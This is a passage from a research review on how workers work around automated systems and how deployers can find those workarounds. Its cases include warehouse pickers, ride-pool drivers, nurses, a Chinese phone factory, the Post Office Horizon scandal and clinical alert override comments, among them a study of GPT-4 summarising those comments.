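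Workers learn the tricks from one another but mostly use them alone. Cheon and Erickson found little sign of collective action, apart from small favours such as scanning an item for a friend who had gone to the bathroom. They suggest several reasons. The system measures each person separately, which makes the rate a private problem. Most workstations isolate workers, and the pace leaves little time for talk, so they get most of their information from the online communities. Amazon also watches for attempts to organise and works to stop them. Hundreds of pickers may therefore use the same trick to deal with a bad route without any of them raising the route as a shared complaint.

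Cheon and Erickson explain the tricks with the idea of a "work game", which the sociologist Michael Burawoy developed in a factory in the 1970s. Machine operators there competed to beat their quotas, which made dull work bearable and raised the company's output. The warehouse workers likewise mostly accept the target and look for clever ways to reach it. Cheon and Erickson conclude that the company has little reason to stop them.

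This is convincing for "pick and choose", which breaks no obvious rule and gets the same items packed, but less so for tricks that put false information into the stock records. One interviewee said Amazon's biggest problem was the mismatch between its stock and its online store, and a worker who miscounts while batch scanning adds to that mismatch. Managers may also distort records. One worker described managers who moved hours around in the system to hide poor productivity figures, since they have their own targets.

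### Drivers and couriers

Drivers for app-based services also work alone, but with customers nearby. Sohn and colleagues interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service run by Hyundai, about 18 to 22 months after it started in their area. Its software combines several passengers' trips, chooses the route and decides who gets out first. A detour may save the group time but make one passenger late, and that passenger complains to the driver.

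The drivers described four ways of dealing with this. They watched for trouble, for example by checking a passenger's face in the mirror when a detour appeared on the screen. They apologised for delays they had not caused. They explained the software's decisions, partly by guessing, because they had little information about how it made them. They also changed how they carried out instructions, by taking a shortcut or letting someone out near the official stop. One driver admitted speeding to make up for accumulated delays.

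In the first three cases, the driver still follows the software's route and stops. Only the fourth deviates from them, so only it is likely to show up in the data. The log may record the missed stop but not the passenger's request that explains it, which makes the driver look disobedient. When drivers calm their passengers, the deployer may also see no problem, because the complaints never reach it.

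Sohn and colleagues stress that the software was often doing what its designers intended, which was to serve passengers efficiently as a group. A driver's shortcut therefore suggests that the service has not prepared passengers for detours, or that it gives too little weight to how a delay feels to them. It is poor evidence of an error in the routing calculation. The shortcut can also be a mistake, since it may please one passenger but delay the next.

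Food couriers in India use a simpler workaround. Suvarnapathaki, Shah and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 couriers in Hyderabad for *'The Boring and The Tedious'* and found that they commonly marked themselves as having reached a restaurant or customer before they had. This helped them avoid penalties for lateness, even when slow kitchens or hard-to-find addresses caused it. The false arrival times protect couriers but make the app's travel estimates look accurate, so the company has less reason to correct the estimates and later couriers face the same unrealistic deadlines.

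### Nuclear control rooms

Control-room operators may adapt a system simply to make it more useful. Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns (2000), in *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant Than Meets the Eye*, studied operators at two plants with different control-room equipment during normal operation. They found that the hard part was picking out what mattered among many changes and signals that did not, rather than noticing a faint sign of trouble on an otherwise quiet panel.

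Operators responded by changing the control room to suit the task. An alarm normally warns that a measurement, such as the level in a tank, has crossed a limit. An operator filling a tank could set the limit to the level at which he would need to act, so that the alarm would remind him. Operators also made important displays stand out, for example by leaving open the door of a chart recorder they wanted to watch.

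The operators adapted the alarm because they needed reminders and the control room did not provide enough of them, not to beat a target or avoid blame. The adapted alarm therefore comes close to being a design suggestion. But someone reading the alarm log later could mistake a reminder for a warning, and an operator on the next shift might not know that a colleague had moved the limit.

### Staff who use newer AI systems

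Generative AI can do such varied tasks that it is often unclear what counts as a departure from its intended use. In *Making AI Work*, Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025) report a case that one of them experienced at a university. The plan was to let staff without technical training ask Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about spending from a staff development fund. But the full list of transactions for a single faculty would exceed 35,000 rows a year, which was too much for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

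The employee wrote a program that combined and summarised the data, and gave Copilot the summaries instead. According to the account, this made the tool usable, but office politics took more effort than the programming. Colleagues worried about their jobs, a manager publicly questioned the employee's job title, and a senior leader insisted on central approval. The employee developed the program privately, making it an example of shadow IT, which is software that staff run outside the organisation's official control.

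Lee and colleagues argue that such a workaround completes an unfinished system and should not count as a deviation. That is a reasonable description of the employee's intentions, but it is less helpful to the university, which now depends on a program it does not manage. The summaries may leave out details that a later question needs, and a colleague using Copilot would have no obvious way to know. The account also comes from only one participant in the dispute. Newer models can take in much more text, so this obstacle may disappear while others like it remain.

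With other AI systems, workers mainly have to decide whether to follow the output. *From Tool to Agent* reports interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. Their systems included tools for marking possible abnormalities on medical scans, approving or refusing loans, and scheduling shifts. Few of these workers used a chatbot, but their accounts show how disagreeing with a system can have different consequences in each job.

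The doctors kept the final decision, and rejecting the AI's suggestion was a normal part of their work. Bank staff had to explain loan decisions that the software had made. Two of them described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical bills or natural disasters and who they thought deserved an exception. The software gave staff little opportunity to add this information or change the result, so a lack of overrides at the bank would not be evidence of what they thought.

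The managed workers could deviate from the system's choices but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". At a chain where software assigned staff to work stations, a supervisor visited weekly to check that they followed the assignments. One employee said that staff complied for a while after being told off, then went back to their own arrangement.

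These differences make override rates hard to compare between workplaces. A hospital where doctors reject a fifth of suggestions might have a better AI system than an office where staff reject one in a hundred, because the doctors can disagree more easily. The study did not measure override rates, and 16 people are too few to show how common each arrangement is. Still, the recruiting director's account fits well with what happened in the Polish job centres, where the algorithm was much simpler.

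In the interviews, a supply-chain analyst also complained that people who ignore the system's instructions disrupt everyone else's work. A worker who swaps stations sees that the swap suits her, but may not see the delay it causes further along. So her deviation is good evidence about her own task but weaker evidence about the whole schedule.

### What different motives reveal

Staff who deviate to protect a client usually believe the system has missed something about that person. The Polish clerk who adjusted a profile may have known that the client wanted to work and would benefit from a course. Her adjustment shows that she thought the categories did not fit the case, but not that she was right to change the profile, because programme places were scarce and she did not meet the people who might have lost one. The evidence that the categories are at fault would be stronger if clerks in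 different offices independently made the same adjustment for the same kind of client.

A deviation made to meet a target is mainly evidence about the target. Pickers who fetch chocolate bars before popcorn machines reveal a weakness in how Amazon measures effort, whether or not the warehouse is otherwise well run. Such deviations also distort the measure. A difference between two pickers' rates may reflect how many tricks each one knows. If the company raises the target because so many people reach it, the workers who don't use tricks will struggle most.

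When staff work around a system to protect themselves, the workaround is evidence of the penalties they expect. A courier who falsely reports an early arrival expects the company to blame him for other people's delays, and he may well be right. The same motive can lead staff to comply fully, as when a clerk accepts a result she thinks is wrong because changing it would draw attention to her. A deployer that punishes deviations may therefore get both false records and silent agreement, and learn little from either about whether the system's decisions are good.

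Staff often have several motives for a workaround. The picker who printed barcodes wanted a higher rate, but she also thought the computer's routes were wasteful. One way to find her main motive is to ask whether she would stop if the routes improved, or only if the target fell. A company could test this by improving the routes in one part of the warehouse, lowering the target in another, and checking where the workaround stops.

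Asking workers directly is easier but less reliable, since people tend to give the more flattering reason. A driver may say he took a shortcut to help the passenger when he was really worried about his rating, which passengers set. Most of the studies of drivers, couriers and warehouse staff rely on such accounts. The warehouse workers' accounts are perhaps more believable because they are unflattering. Several workers said openly that they were trying to make their numbers look better.

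## Why workarounds seldom reach the people who run the system

A company that doesn't know its pickers print barcodes can't find out why they do it. Often the company doesn't know, even when the pickers would benefit from a repair. Staff who have got past an obstacle have little reason to mention it, and some hide their workarounds because they expect blame or a long argument.

### Solved problems go unreported

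In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) drew on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as a nurse forgetting a patient's drugs for a whole shift. The other 166 were what they call problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing or something was in the way. The study was not specifically about automated systems, but nurses deal with a scanner that won't scan much as they deal with a missing drug.

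In 93 percent of the problems, the nurse did what was necessary to continue caring for the patient, but told nobody and did not look for the cause. Only 7 percent of responses went further, which would be about a dozen of the 166. Tucker and Edmondson included in this group anything that drew attention to the problem, even a phone call to the department responsible. According to PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which summarises an earlier report by Tucker's team, the system changed as a result in only one instance.

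A night nurse ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit and brought back extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients had clean beds within minutes, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever stocked her own ward had no sign that the linen there had run out.

The nurses worked hard, and most of those observed for a whole shift stayed on afterwards, unpaid, for an average of 45 minutes. But according to the Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem*, their average task took two minutes, and documenting a problem could take seven. As a made-up example, suppose a nurse has to spend five minutes fetching linen every two weeks, so a repair would save her 130 minutes a year. If she thinks a report has a one-in-twenty chance of leading to a repair, she can expect it to save her 6.5 minutes, slightly less than the seven it takes to make. For a ward of 20 nurses with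 the same problem, the expected saving is 130 minutes, so the report is well worth making for the hospital even though it isn't for her.

Reporting is also awkward because the cause usually lies elsewhere. In 91 percent of the problems, the nurse had not properly received information or materials, which often came from another department. When nurses needed help, they tended to ask someone they knew well instead of the person best placed to fix the cause. One nurse did phone another unit's manager about a specialised bed that a new colleague had left on the wrong ward, but began by saying, "I don't want to get anyone in trouble". With software, the people who can make changes are often even more distant from staff, since they may work for another company.

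Most of the nurses interviewed also said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle, and 70 percent believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions alone. One said that if she took a small problem to her manager, the manager would tell her to solve it herself. Hospitals value this self-reliance, but it makes their most capable nurses poor sources of information about what is broken. Tucker and Edmondson suggest that a hospital that wants to learn should instead value the "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the supply department about it.

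The pattern sustains itself. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to avoidable failures, which left them less time to get anything fixed. Some had given up, and one recalled that nurses on her floor had stopped suggesting changes because nobody listened. Tucker and Edmondson think that when a manager in such a hospital hears few complaints, it is more likely because the manager is seldom there or does not welcome bad news than because all is well. The manager also sees that patients are cared for, and may conclude that there are no problems. Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend time on the wards, an idea that Tucker and Singer later tested in a hospital trial.

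The 7 percent figure is probably roughly right, though it could be too low or too high. An observer would have missed a nurse who raised a problem at a meeting the following week. But Tucker and Edmondson chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so ordinary hospitals may do worse.

### Easy workarounds and hard ones

If staff keep quiet because a workaround has solved their problem, they should speak up more when the workaround is a nuisance. Tucker tested this with hospital nurses in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures* (2016). The nurses carried out medication tasks without knowing that two of the supplies they needed were missing. They could get both from a small satellite pharmacy, which was close to half the nurses, chosen at random, and far from the rest.

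The room also held supplies that would work, but using them was risky and against hospital policy. A nurse could use them or walk to the pharmacy, which policy allowed. Tucker recorded which option each nurse chose and whether the nurse contributed an idea for preventing the problem.

Nurses who worked far from the pharmacy were more likely to contribute an idea to the organisation, which supports the view that an easy workaround keeps a problem hidden. But they were also less likely to use the workaround that policy allowed, and the long walk made unsafe improvisation more tempting.

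A second experiment varied both the distance to the pharmacy and how easily the nurse could reach the "process owner", the person responsible for the process that had failed. Among nurses far from the pharmacy, those who could easily reach this person were more likely to stay within policy. Tucker concludes that hospitals could hear about more failures by deliberately making them hard to work around, provided staff can easily reach someone who can deal with them. Without that access, the extra difficulty is likely to push nurses towards breaking the rules.

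Because Tucker assigned the nurses at random, the difference in distance explains their behaviour better than any difference in character. Observation alone could not have shown this. The recommendation is harder to accept, because on a real ward patients also suffer from the extra difficulty, and a nurse who sees nothing come of her first few ideas may stop offering them, as the nurses on Tucker and Edmondson's wards did. Making the process owner easy to reach is the safer half of the advice.

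Like the nearby pharmacy, the taped barcode takes almost no effort to use, so a ward that has one will probably send few reports of wet wristbands. If the hospital removes the barcode, reports may increase for a while, but nurses may also use riskier ways of getting the scan done unless they can reach somebody who will replace the wristbands.

### Hiding good methods from managers

Staff sometimes hide workarounds that they know are improvements. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a phone factory in southern China with 14,000 staff. Its managers believed in openness and expected a good method on one assembly line to spread quickly to the rest. They could see across the production floor, hat colours showed each worker's job, and boards and computers displayed each line's output.

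Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers knew who they were. Almost at once, co-workers taught the students "a ton of little tricks" for working faster or more safely, but told them to stop using these whenever a manager or customer came near. Lookouts passed on warnings, and the open floor let workers see visitors coming from a long way off.

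The students found several kinds of concealment:

- **Scanning.** Workers were supposed to put barcoded covers on circuit boards, then take each board out of its rack again to scan it. They scanned the barcodes first, while these were still on the roll, which meant handling each board only once.
- **Staffing.** The rules allowed one worker per station, but a student counted 17 people at 13 stations. Before an important visit, the newest workers had to wait in a rest area out of sight.
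- **Reporting.** On one line, a board by the floor always showed that the line had made exactly its target of 240 units in the past hour. The man who filled it in did not look at the computer's count.

There was nothing wrong with the scanning trick, and the company would presumably have liked to know about it. The factory paid workers by the shift, so they had no financial reason to work faster. They kept quiet because explaining a better method was difficult and could get them into trouble. A former line leader said that management would ask how much an idea was worth, and workers did not have the data to answer. If something went wrong while a line was departing from its instructions, managers would blame the departure, even if it was an attempt to fix the fault. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and Bernstein found that lines slowed down when managers were watching.

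He returned some months later to run a field experiment. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but a worker told one of his new student recruits that the workers would get more done behind a curtain, so he tested that instead. He chose two of 16 production lines at random and curtained them off for five months. Each line ran a day and a night shift, so the experiment compared four line-shifts with 28 others.

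The four curtained lines averaged 216.0 defect-free units an hour before the curtains went up and 240.0 afterwards. Output on the uncurtained lines barely changed, from 219.1 to 218.2. Relative to those lines, the curtained lines gained 24.9 units an hour, or 11.5 percent. Bernstein describes the improvement as up to 10 to 15 percent. His models that allow for lasting differences between individual lines give smaller gains of about 7 to 8 percent.

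People sometimes work harder just because they know someone is studying them. Bernstein thinks this is unlikely to explain the result, because output rose on both shifts even though the night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing.

The student recruits saw workers inside learn one another's jobs and move to wherever work was piling up. The workers tried 16 new ideas in the first week. On one line, the testing software gave error messages in English, which most workers could not read, so they had to stop and wait for an engineer. A line supporter, the supervisor's deputy, asked them to copy the messages down, got a manager to translate them and posted the translations beside the computer. Many of the errors needed only another try.

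The curtain did not make the workers franker with management, at least at first. They moved the reporting boards outside it and kept writing smooth, on-target figures on them, while screens inside showed the true count. But the factory's computers still recorded real output, and after about a month analysts noticed the improvement. Managers and others then came to see how the lines were doing it. By then the workers had evidence that their methods worked, which they had lacked before.

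The experiment took place in one factory and put curtains around only two lines, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Bernstein's most cautious estimate is a gain of 21.2 units, with a standard error of 9.6, so the plausible range is about 2 to 40. He could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the factory was first in its busiest season and then changed its products and much of its workforce. He also tested privacy only for a group, and privacy for one person might have different effects.

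The result also would not carry over easily to every workplace. The factory counted only units without defects, so workers could not raise their measured output with a trick that ruined the phones. A hospital keeps no running count of drugs given to the right patient. More privacy on a ward might encourage useful experiments, but it would also make the taped barcode safer to use and harder to find. Still, it seems likely that in other workplaces, too, watching people more closely can leave managers knowing less about how they work, as Alter's account of monitoring would predict.

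### Fear of speaking up

Several of the nurses and factory workers expected to look incompetent or get into trouble if they spoke up. Researchers call the opposite condition psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can raise concerns, question decisions and admit doubt without suffering for it. Where psychological safety is low, staff may reject a system's advice without telling anyone what is wrong with it.

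Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) studied part of this question in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*. Between January and March 2025, they surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, which was gradually introducing AI tools that scored patients' risk of getting worse, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for records. The nurses read about eight situations, such as a risk score that flags a stable patient as high-risk, and said how likely they would be to override, dismiss or modify the advice.

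Alert fatigue, the numbness that follows too many alerts, was most strongly linked to the intention to override. On a scale from 8 to 40, intention scores averaged 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high fatigue. Nurses who reported less psychological safety also had a stronger intention to override, even after the researchers adjusted for fatigue, workload and other factors.

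Moral distress, the strain of feeling unable to do what one believes is right, statistically accounted for about a third of the link between fatigue and overriding. This indirect link through moral distress was more than three times as strong where psychological safety was low as where it was high. This may be because nurses who can discuss a bad alert with colleagues are less inclined to reject the next one without considering it.

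If the pattern holds for real behaviour, many of a hospital's overrides would come from the teams least willing to explain them. The hospital would see the overrides in the log but would struggle to tell whether a bad alert or a nurse's exhaustion led to them.

The survey cannot establish this. It measured everything at one time, so it does not show whether low safety leads to overriding or a badly run ward produces both. The researchers recorded what nurses said they would do and had no override logs to compare with the answers. Only about a fifth of the nurses had received formal training on any of the tools, so some may have been expressing a general view of AI. The researchers also did not ask whether nurses reported faulty alerts. The case that fear causes silence therefore rests more on what workers told Bernstein's students, and Tucker and Edmondson, than on these figures. Staff have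 a more concrete reason to be afraid when deployers penalise overrides.

### The Horizon shortfalls

Sub-postmasters, who ran British Post Office branches under contract, paid heavily to cover false shortfalls created by faulty software, and their payments helped to hide the faults. The software, Horizon, was used for branch accounts from around 2000. Sub-postmasters regularly counted their cash and compared it with the amount Horizon calculated they should have. If the cash fell short, the Post Office generally expected them to make up the difference. Faults in Horizon sometimes produced a shortfall when no money was missing.

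Suppose Horizon shows £12,000 but the branch has £10,000. The sub-postmaster has checked everything twice and cannot find a mistake. She must balance the accounts to keep trading, so she puts in £2,000 of her own savings. The cash now matches Horizon's figure, and the branch opens as usual the next morning.

When a sub-postmaster pays to cover a false shortfall, the accounts look the same as if she had repaid a real loss. If an assistant had given out £2,000 too much in change, they would also show a shortfall followed by a payment. To anyone reading them later, the accounts suggest that Horizon had caught a genuine discrepancy, so the software looked more accurate the more reliably sub-postmasters paid.

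Paying is an unusual kind of workaround, because the sub-postmaster was complying with the Post Office's own demand for the money. But the count was meant to compare the software's figure with the cash the branch really had, and adding her own money defeated that purpose. Other sub-postmasters declared cash they did not have. This was a workaround in the ordinary sense, because it balanced the accounts in a way the rules forbade. It hid the fault just as well, and it exposed them to prosecution for false accounting.

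Hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongly accused of theft and fraud because of faults in Horizon, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation*. The government set up the inquiry in 2020 and in 2021 gave it legal powers to compel evidence. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025, covering compensation and the harm done to people. According to the inquiry's summary, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), Williams uses 17 first-hand accounts to show the scale of the suffering.

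The workaround only partly explains why the faults stayed hidden for so long. Many sub-postmasters reported that the figures were wrong, but the Post Office did not believe them. Its chair, Nigel Railton, admitted in a statement on the day the first volume appeared that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). The payments would have made disbelief easier, because a manager who already trusted the software could think that a sub-postmaster who complained and then paid had accepted the loss.

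Each sub-postmaster also saw only her own branch. She could know that she had not taken the money, but could not easily tell a software fault from a mistake by her staff. The Post Office had the accounts of every branch and was far better placed to ask why so many honest people seemed to be losing money. Why it failed to do so is partly a question about its culture, which the inquiry also set out to examine. A year after the inquiry's first volume, Williams was still working on the rest (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026).

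## What traces workarounds leave and how they are found

Staff seldom report their workarounds, so a deployer usually has to look for them in its own records. What it can learn depends on the trace each workaround left.

| Trace | Example | What the deployer can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged override | A doctor dismisses a warning about two drugs | Who rejected which warning, and when |
| Chosen or typed reason | The doctor adds that the patient has taken both drugs for years | Sometimes, why the warning was wrong |
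| Unusual sequence of events | A nurse enters a whole shift's blood pressures within two minutes | That the order or timing of the work was odd |
| Record that looks compliant | A nurse scans a taped copy of a wristband | An ordinary scan |
| No record | A nurse works from a handwritten list of drugs | Nothing |

One soaked wristband can lead to several of these, depending on what the nurse does about it.

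### Alerts and their override rates

Most research on logged overrides concerns clinical decision support alerts, which are messages that hospital software generates from a rule, an order, an entry in the patient's record or a predictive model. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, distinguish these alerts from bedside monitor alarms, which depend on a sensor's reading. A typical alert warns a doctor that a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. Some alerts appear at the side of the screen without interrupting the doctor, while others require the doctor to accept or override the recommendation before carrying on.

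Doctors override most of the alerts they see. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. Koppel and colleagues found far lower rates for barcode checks, but the two can't be compared directly. The barcode rates are a share of all checks, including the many that went smoothly, whereas the alert rates are a share of alerts only.

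Narrowly targeted alerts can do better. One warns prescribers about common anti-inflammatory painkillers when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that staff overrode it 882 times out of 2,361, or 37 percent. They overrode the same alert 4 percent of the time in emergency care and 57 percent of the time in rheumatology. The log doesn't show why. Rheumatologists may know these drugs and their patients better, or they may have fewer alternatives to offer.

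A high override rate does not show that an alert is faulty. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, expert reviewers judged from 29 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate. The rate is more useful for deciding where to look first. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023 at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

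Eight of the 11 alerts had steady override rates of between 86 and 99 percent. A panel of more than 30 experts could explain most of these rates. One alert reminded doctors to verify the medicines a patient took at home, but it appeared whenever a doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Four others existed mainly to satisfy regulations.

In April 2023, staff suddenly began overriding an infection-control alert much more often, and the panel could not explain why. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with users pointed to a change in the clinic's COVID-19 policy, which had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Al Wahsh and colleagues note that the clinic's dashboards could show such a trend but not the reason for it.

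Like alert systems, the automated dispensing cabinets that store drugs on many wards log overrides. An override lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, mentions queues and confusion about the rules as possible reasons for unnecessary overrides. It also describes a proposal to tie override access to the reason for needing the drug, which would show the hospital what to fix.

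### Reasons chosen from a list

Many systems ask for a reason whenever someone overrides an alert. A menu of reasons makes the answers easy to count, but staff in a hurry tend to pick whatever closes the window. In two Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 37.7 percent of overrides of drug alerts, and for another 43.3 percent they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the doctor approved it. They typed their own text in under 0.5 percent of cases, and 68 percent of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). Counting completed reason fields would therefore greatly overstate how much these hospitals knew about why alerts were overridden.

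Other override reasons are promises to do something later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* followed a single alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, and the reason users chose most often was that they would measure the blood pressure again. Such an override may be sensible, but only a later entry in the patient's record can show whether anyone took the second measurement. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found many such promises in the menus for drug interaction alerts. Some of the menu options had nothing to do with drug interactions.

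### Irritated comments

Free text is harder to count but can reveal much more. At Partners HealthCare, a large health system in Boston, a student reviewing overrides noticed by chance that some comments sounded angry. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then tested whether such comments could be used to find faulty alerts systematically.

Between May 2015 and March 2017, staff saw alerts from 282 rules. Aaron and colleagues examined the 120 rules with ten or more override comments. Aaron read up to 50 comments per rule, 4,868 in all, and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic. If the logic had worked but ignored an important fact in the patient's record, the rule counted as "not broken, but could be improved". A second researcher reviewed every classification,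 and the two discussed any disagreements.

They found 62 broken rules, 13 that could be improved and 45 with no fault. The first two groups, 75 rules in all, made up 62.5 percent of the rules examined and 26.6 percent of all rules in use. A single misfire was enough to class a rule as broken, so these figures do not show what share of alerts were wrong. The share of faulty rules among all those in use could well have been higher, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with few or no comments.

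The comments often pointed to the fault. One rule triggered an alert when a patient taking the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Users complained that the patient had a recent, normal result. The laboratory sometimes entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the blood cells in the sample had burst) where the rule required a number, and this set off the alert. After the hospital corrected the logic, the alert went from appearing 977 times a week to 474.

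Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one called carvedilol. The software filed carvedilol under a different drug class, which the rule did not cover. One user identified the missing drug by writing "On carvedilol!!!!!!!". Another wrote "you are stupid", which did not identify the fault but suggested that the rule was worth checking.

Hospitals with thousands of comments need a way to decide which rules to check first, so Aaron and colleagues compared three methods of ranking them:

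- The simplest used the number of comments per alert, on the theory that people comment more on bad alerts.
- Another used a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested annoyance, and ranked each rule by the share of its comments that contained any of them.
- The third was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program. Aaron labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not. From these, the program learned how often each word and pair of words occurred in the two groups, then used those frequencies to classify the remaining comments.

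| Ranking method | Malfunctioning rules among the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 8 | 0.487 |
| Irritated words | 16 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A random order would have put about 12 malfunctioning rules in the top 20. Counting comments therefore did slightly worse than chance, probably because staff often use the comment box to explain a clinical decision when they have no complaint. The word list worked nearly as well as the classifier and took much less effort to prepare.

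The hospital chose neither as a filter. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so its staff could read all of them. They began receiving a daily email of the previous day's comments, with the irritated ones highlighted.

Comments can also reveal errors missed by another common check, which is to watch for sudden changes in how often an alert appears. A rule that has been wrong since it was written may produce the same number of alerts every week, but its users will still complain in their comments.

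### Comments and feedback links

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when two health systems began doing this kind of reading routinely. They were the Boston system, by then renamed Mass General Brigham, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Both also added a feedback link to every alert, shown as smiling, neutral and frowning faces. Clicking a face opened a comment window, and the comments went immediately to the team in charge of alerts.

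From January 2019 to June 2022, the two systems displayed about 47 million alerts. Staff typed 623,270 override comments but left only 2,639 through the feedback link, a ratio of 236 to one. Rubins and colleagues suggest that staff use the override box more because it is already part of the task. To use the feedback link, they have to click on a face and briefly stop work to help improve the software. A nurse deciding whether to report missing linen faces a similar choice.

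The feedback comments were more likely to call for a change to the alert. Rubins and colleagues sorted 100 feedback comments and 100 override comments by content. In 19 percent of the 200, the user indicated that the alert had appeared wrongly, and in 14 percent that it had gone to the wrong person. Another 12 percent concerned facts that the rule could not read, such as a spoken agreement with a colleague. In 22 percent, the user gave a clinical reason for the override, for instance that the patient was going home that day. Five percent were compliments. Override comments made up half the sample but more than 99 percent of all comments, so these shares do not describe a typical override comment.

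The feedback link quickly exposed a faulty rule at one hospital. The rule was meant to alert anaesthetists to patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can react dangerously with other drugs. Someone preparing an information sheet changed it to apply to every adult so that it would be easier to take a screenshot, and the altered version went live by mistake. Complaints came through the link within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the rule within four hours, after the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in one or two encounters a day. Reports also came through the ordinary IT help desk, but more slowly, and the override comments would not have reached the team until the next day.

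A team found a fault in an alert by checking one user's override comment against the patient's record. The alert warned anaesthetists when a patient due for heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the past 24 hours. The user had typed that the patient had "already received beta blocker", and the record showed two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. Nearly all of the alerts had been false, and adding carvedilol to the list cut their number by 97 percent.

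Mass General Brigham's team spent about an hour every working day reading override comments, plus up to half an hour looking into individual cases. The team could not use frowning faces left without a comment, because it could not tell whether the user was unhappy with the alert or with the whole records system.

People who type in the comment box can also wrongly assume that colleagues will read it. When an alert warned that a patient due for an MRI had a metal implant, some users replied "please discuss with patient", presumably thinking the scanning staff would see this, but the software did not pass it on. A hospital that reads override comments only to improve its alerts may therefore find messages about patients that should have reached a colleague earlier.

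### Summaries by language models

Vanderbilt's staff typed 85,886 override comments in the year to September 2023. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could summarise them. They chose eight alerts with 3,919 comments in total. GPT-4 and two doctors with experience of decision support each wrote a summary for every alert. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

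GPT-4's summaries scored higher than the doctors' for completeness, at 3.4 against 2.7. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy, and their clarity scores were nearly equal. The paper's abstract also reports a significant advantage in usefulness, but the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the difference did not meet the threshold the researchers had set. The doctors sometimes overlooked themes in the long lists of comments. For an alert about preventing blood clots, one doctor took "ambulatory" to mean that the patient was in an outpatient clinic, when it meant that the patient was up and walking.

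Cost was not an obstacle even then. Liu and colleagues estimated that a newer version of GPT-4 could process a year of comments on 195 alerts for $8.17. Current models are far more capable, so summary quality is unlikely to be what holds hospitals back.

A bigger concern is that a summary can leave out a rare but important comment. GPT-4 was told to group the comments into key reasons, which favours complaints that many people make. Only one comment exposed the missing carvedilol, and it could easily have been grouped under "already treated" with comments from users who had given the drug after seeing the alert. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model could flag comments for a person to read, which would suit such cases better.

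The study did not test whether anyone fixed an alert because of a summary, and published evidence on this still seems to be lacking. *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (VUMC News, 2024) lists further work with language models and user comments among the projects Vanderbilt was considering. The Mayo Clinic's 2025 account relies on dashboards, expert panels and interviews. Researchers have also studied models that hide alerts a prescriber is likely to override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that these models had shown promise only at single sites. Some hospitals may well use language models to read comments without publishing the results.

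### Searching event logs

Override logs and comments cannot help find workarounds when staff never use the override function. Process mining is another way to look for them. It reconstructs how work was done from an event log, in which each entry gives at least a case (such as one patient's stay), an activity and a time. Many logs also record who performed the activity.

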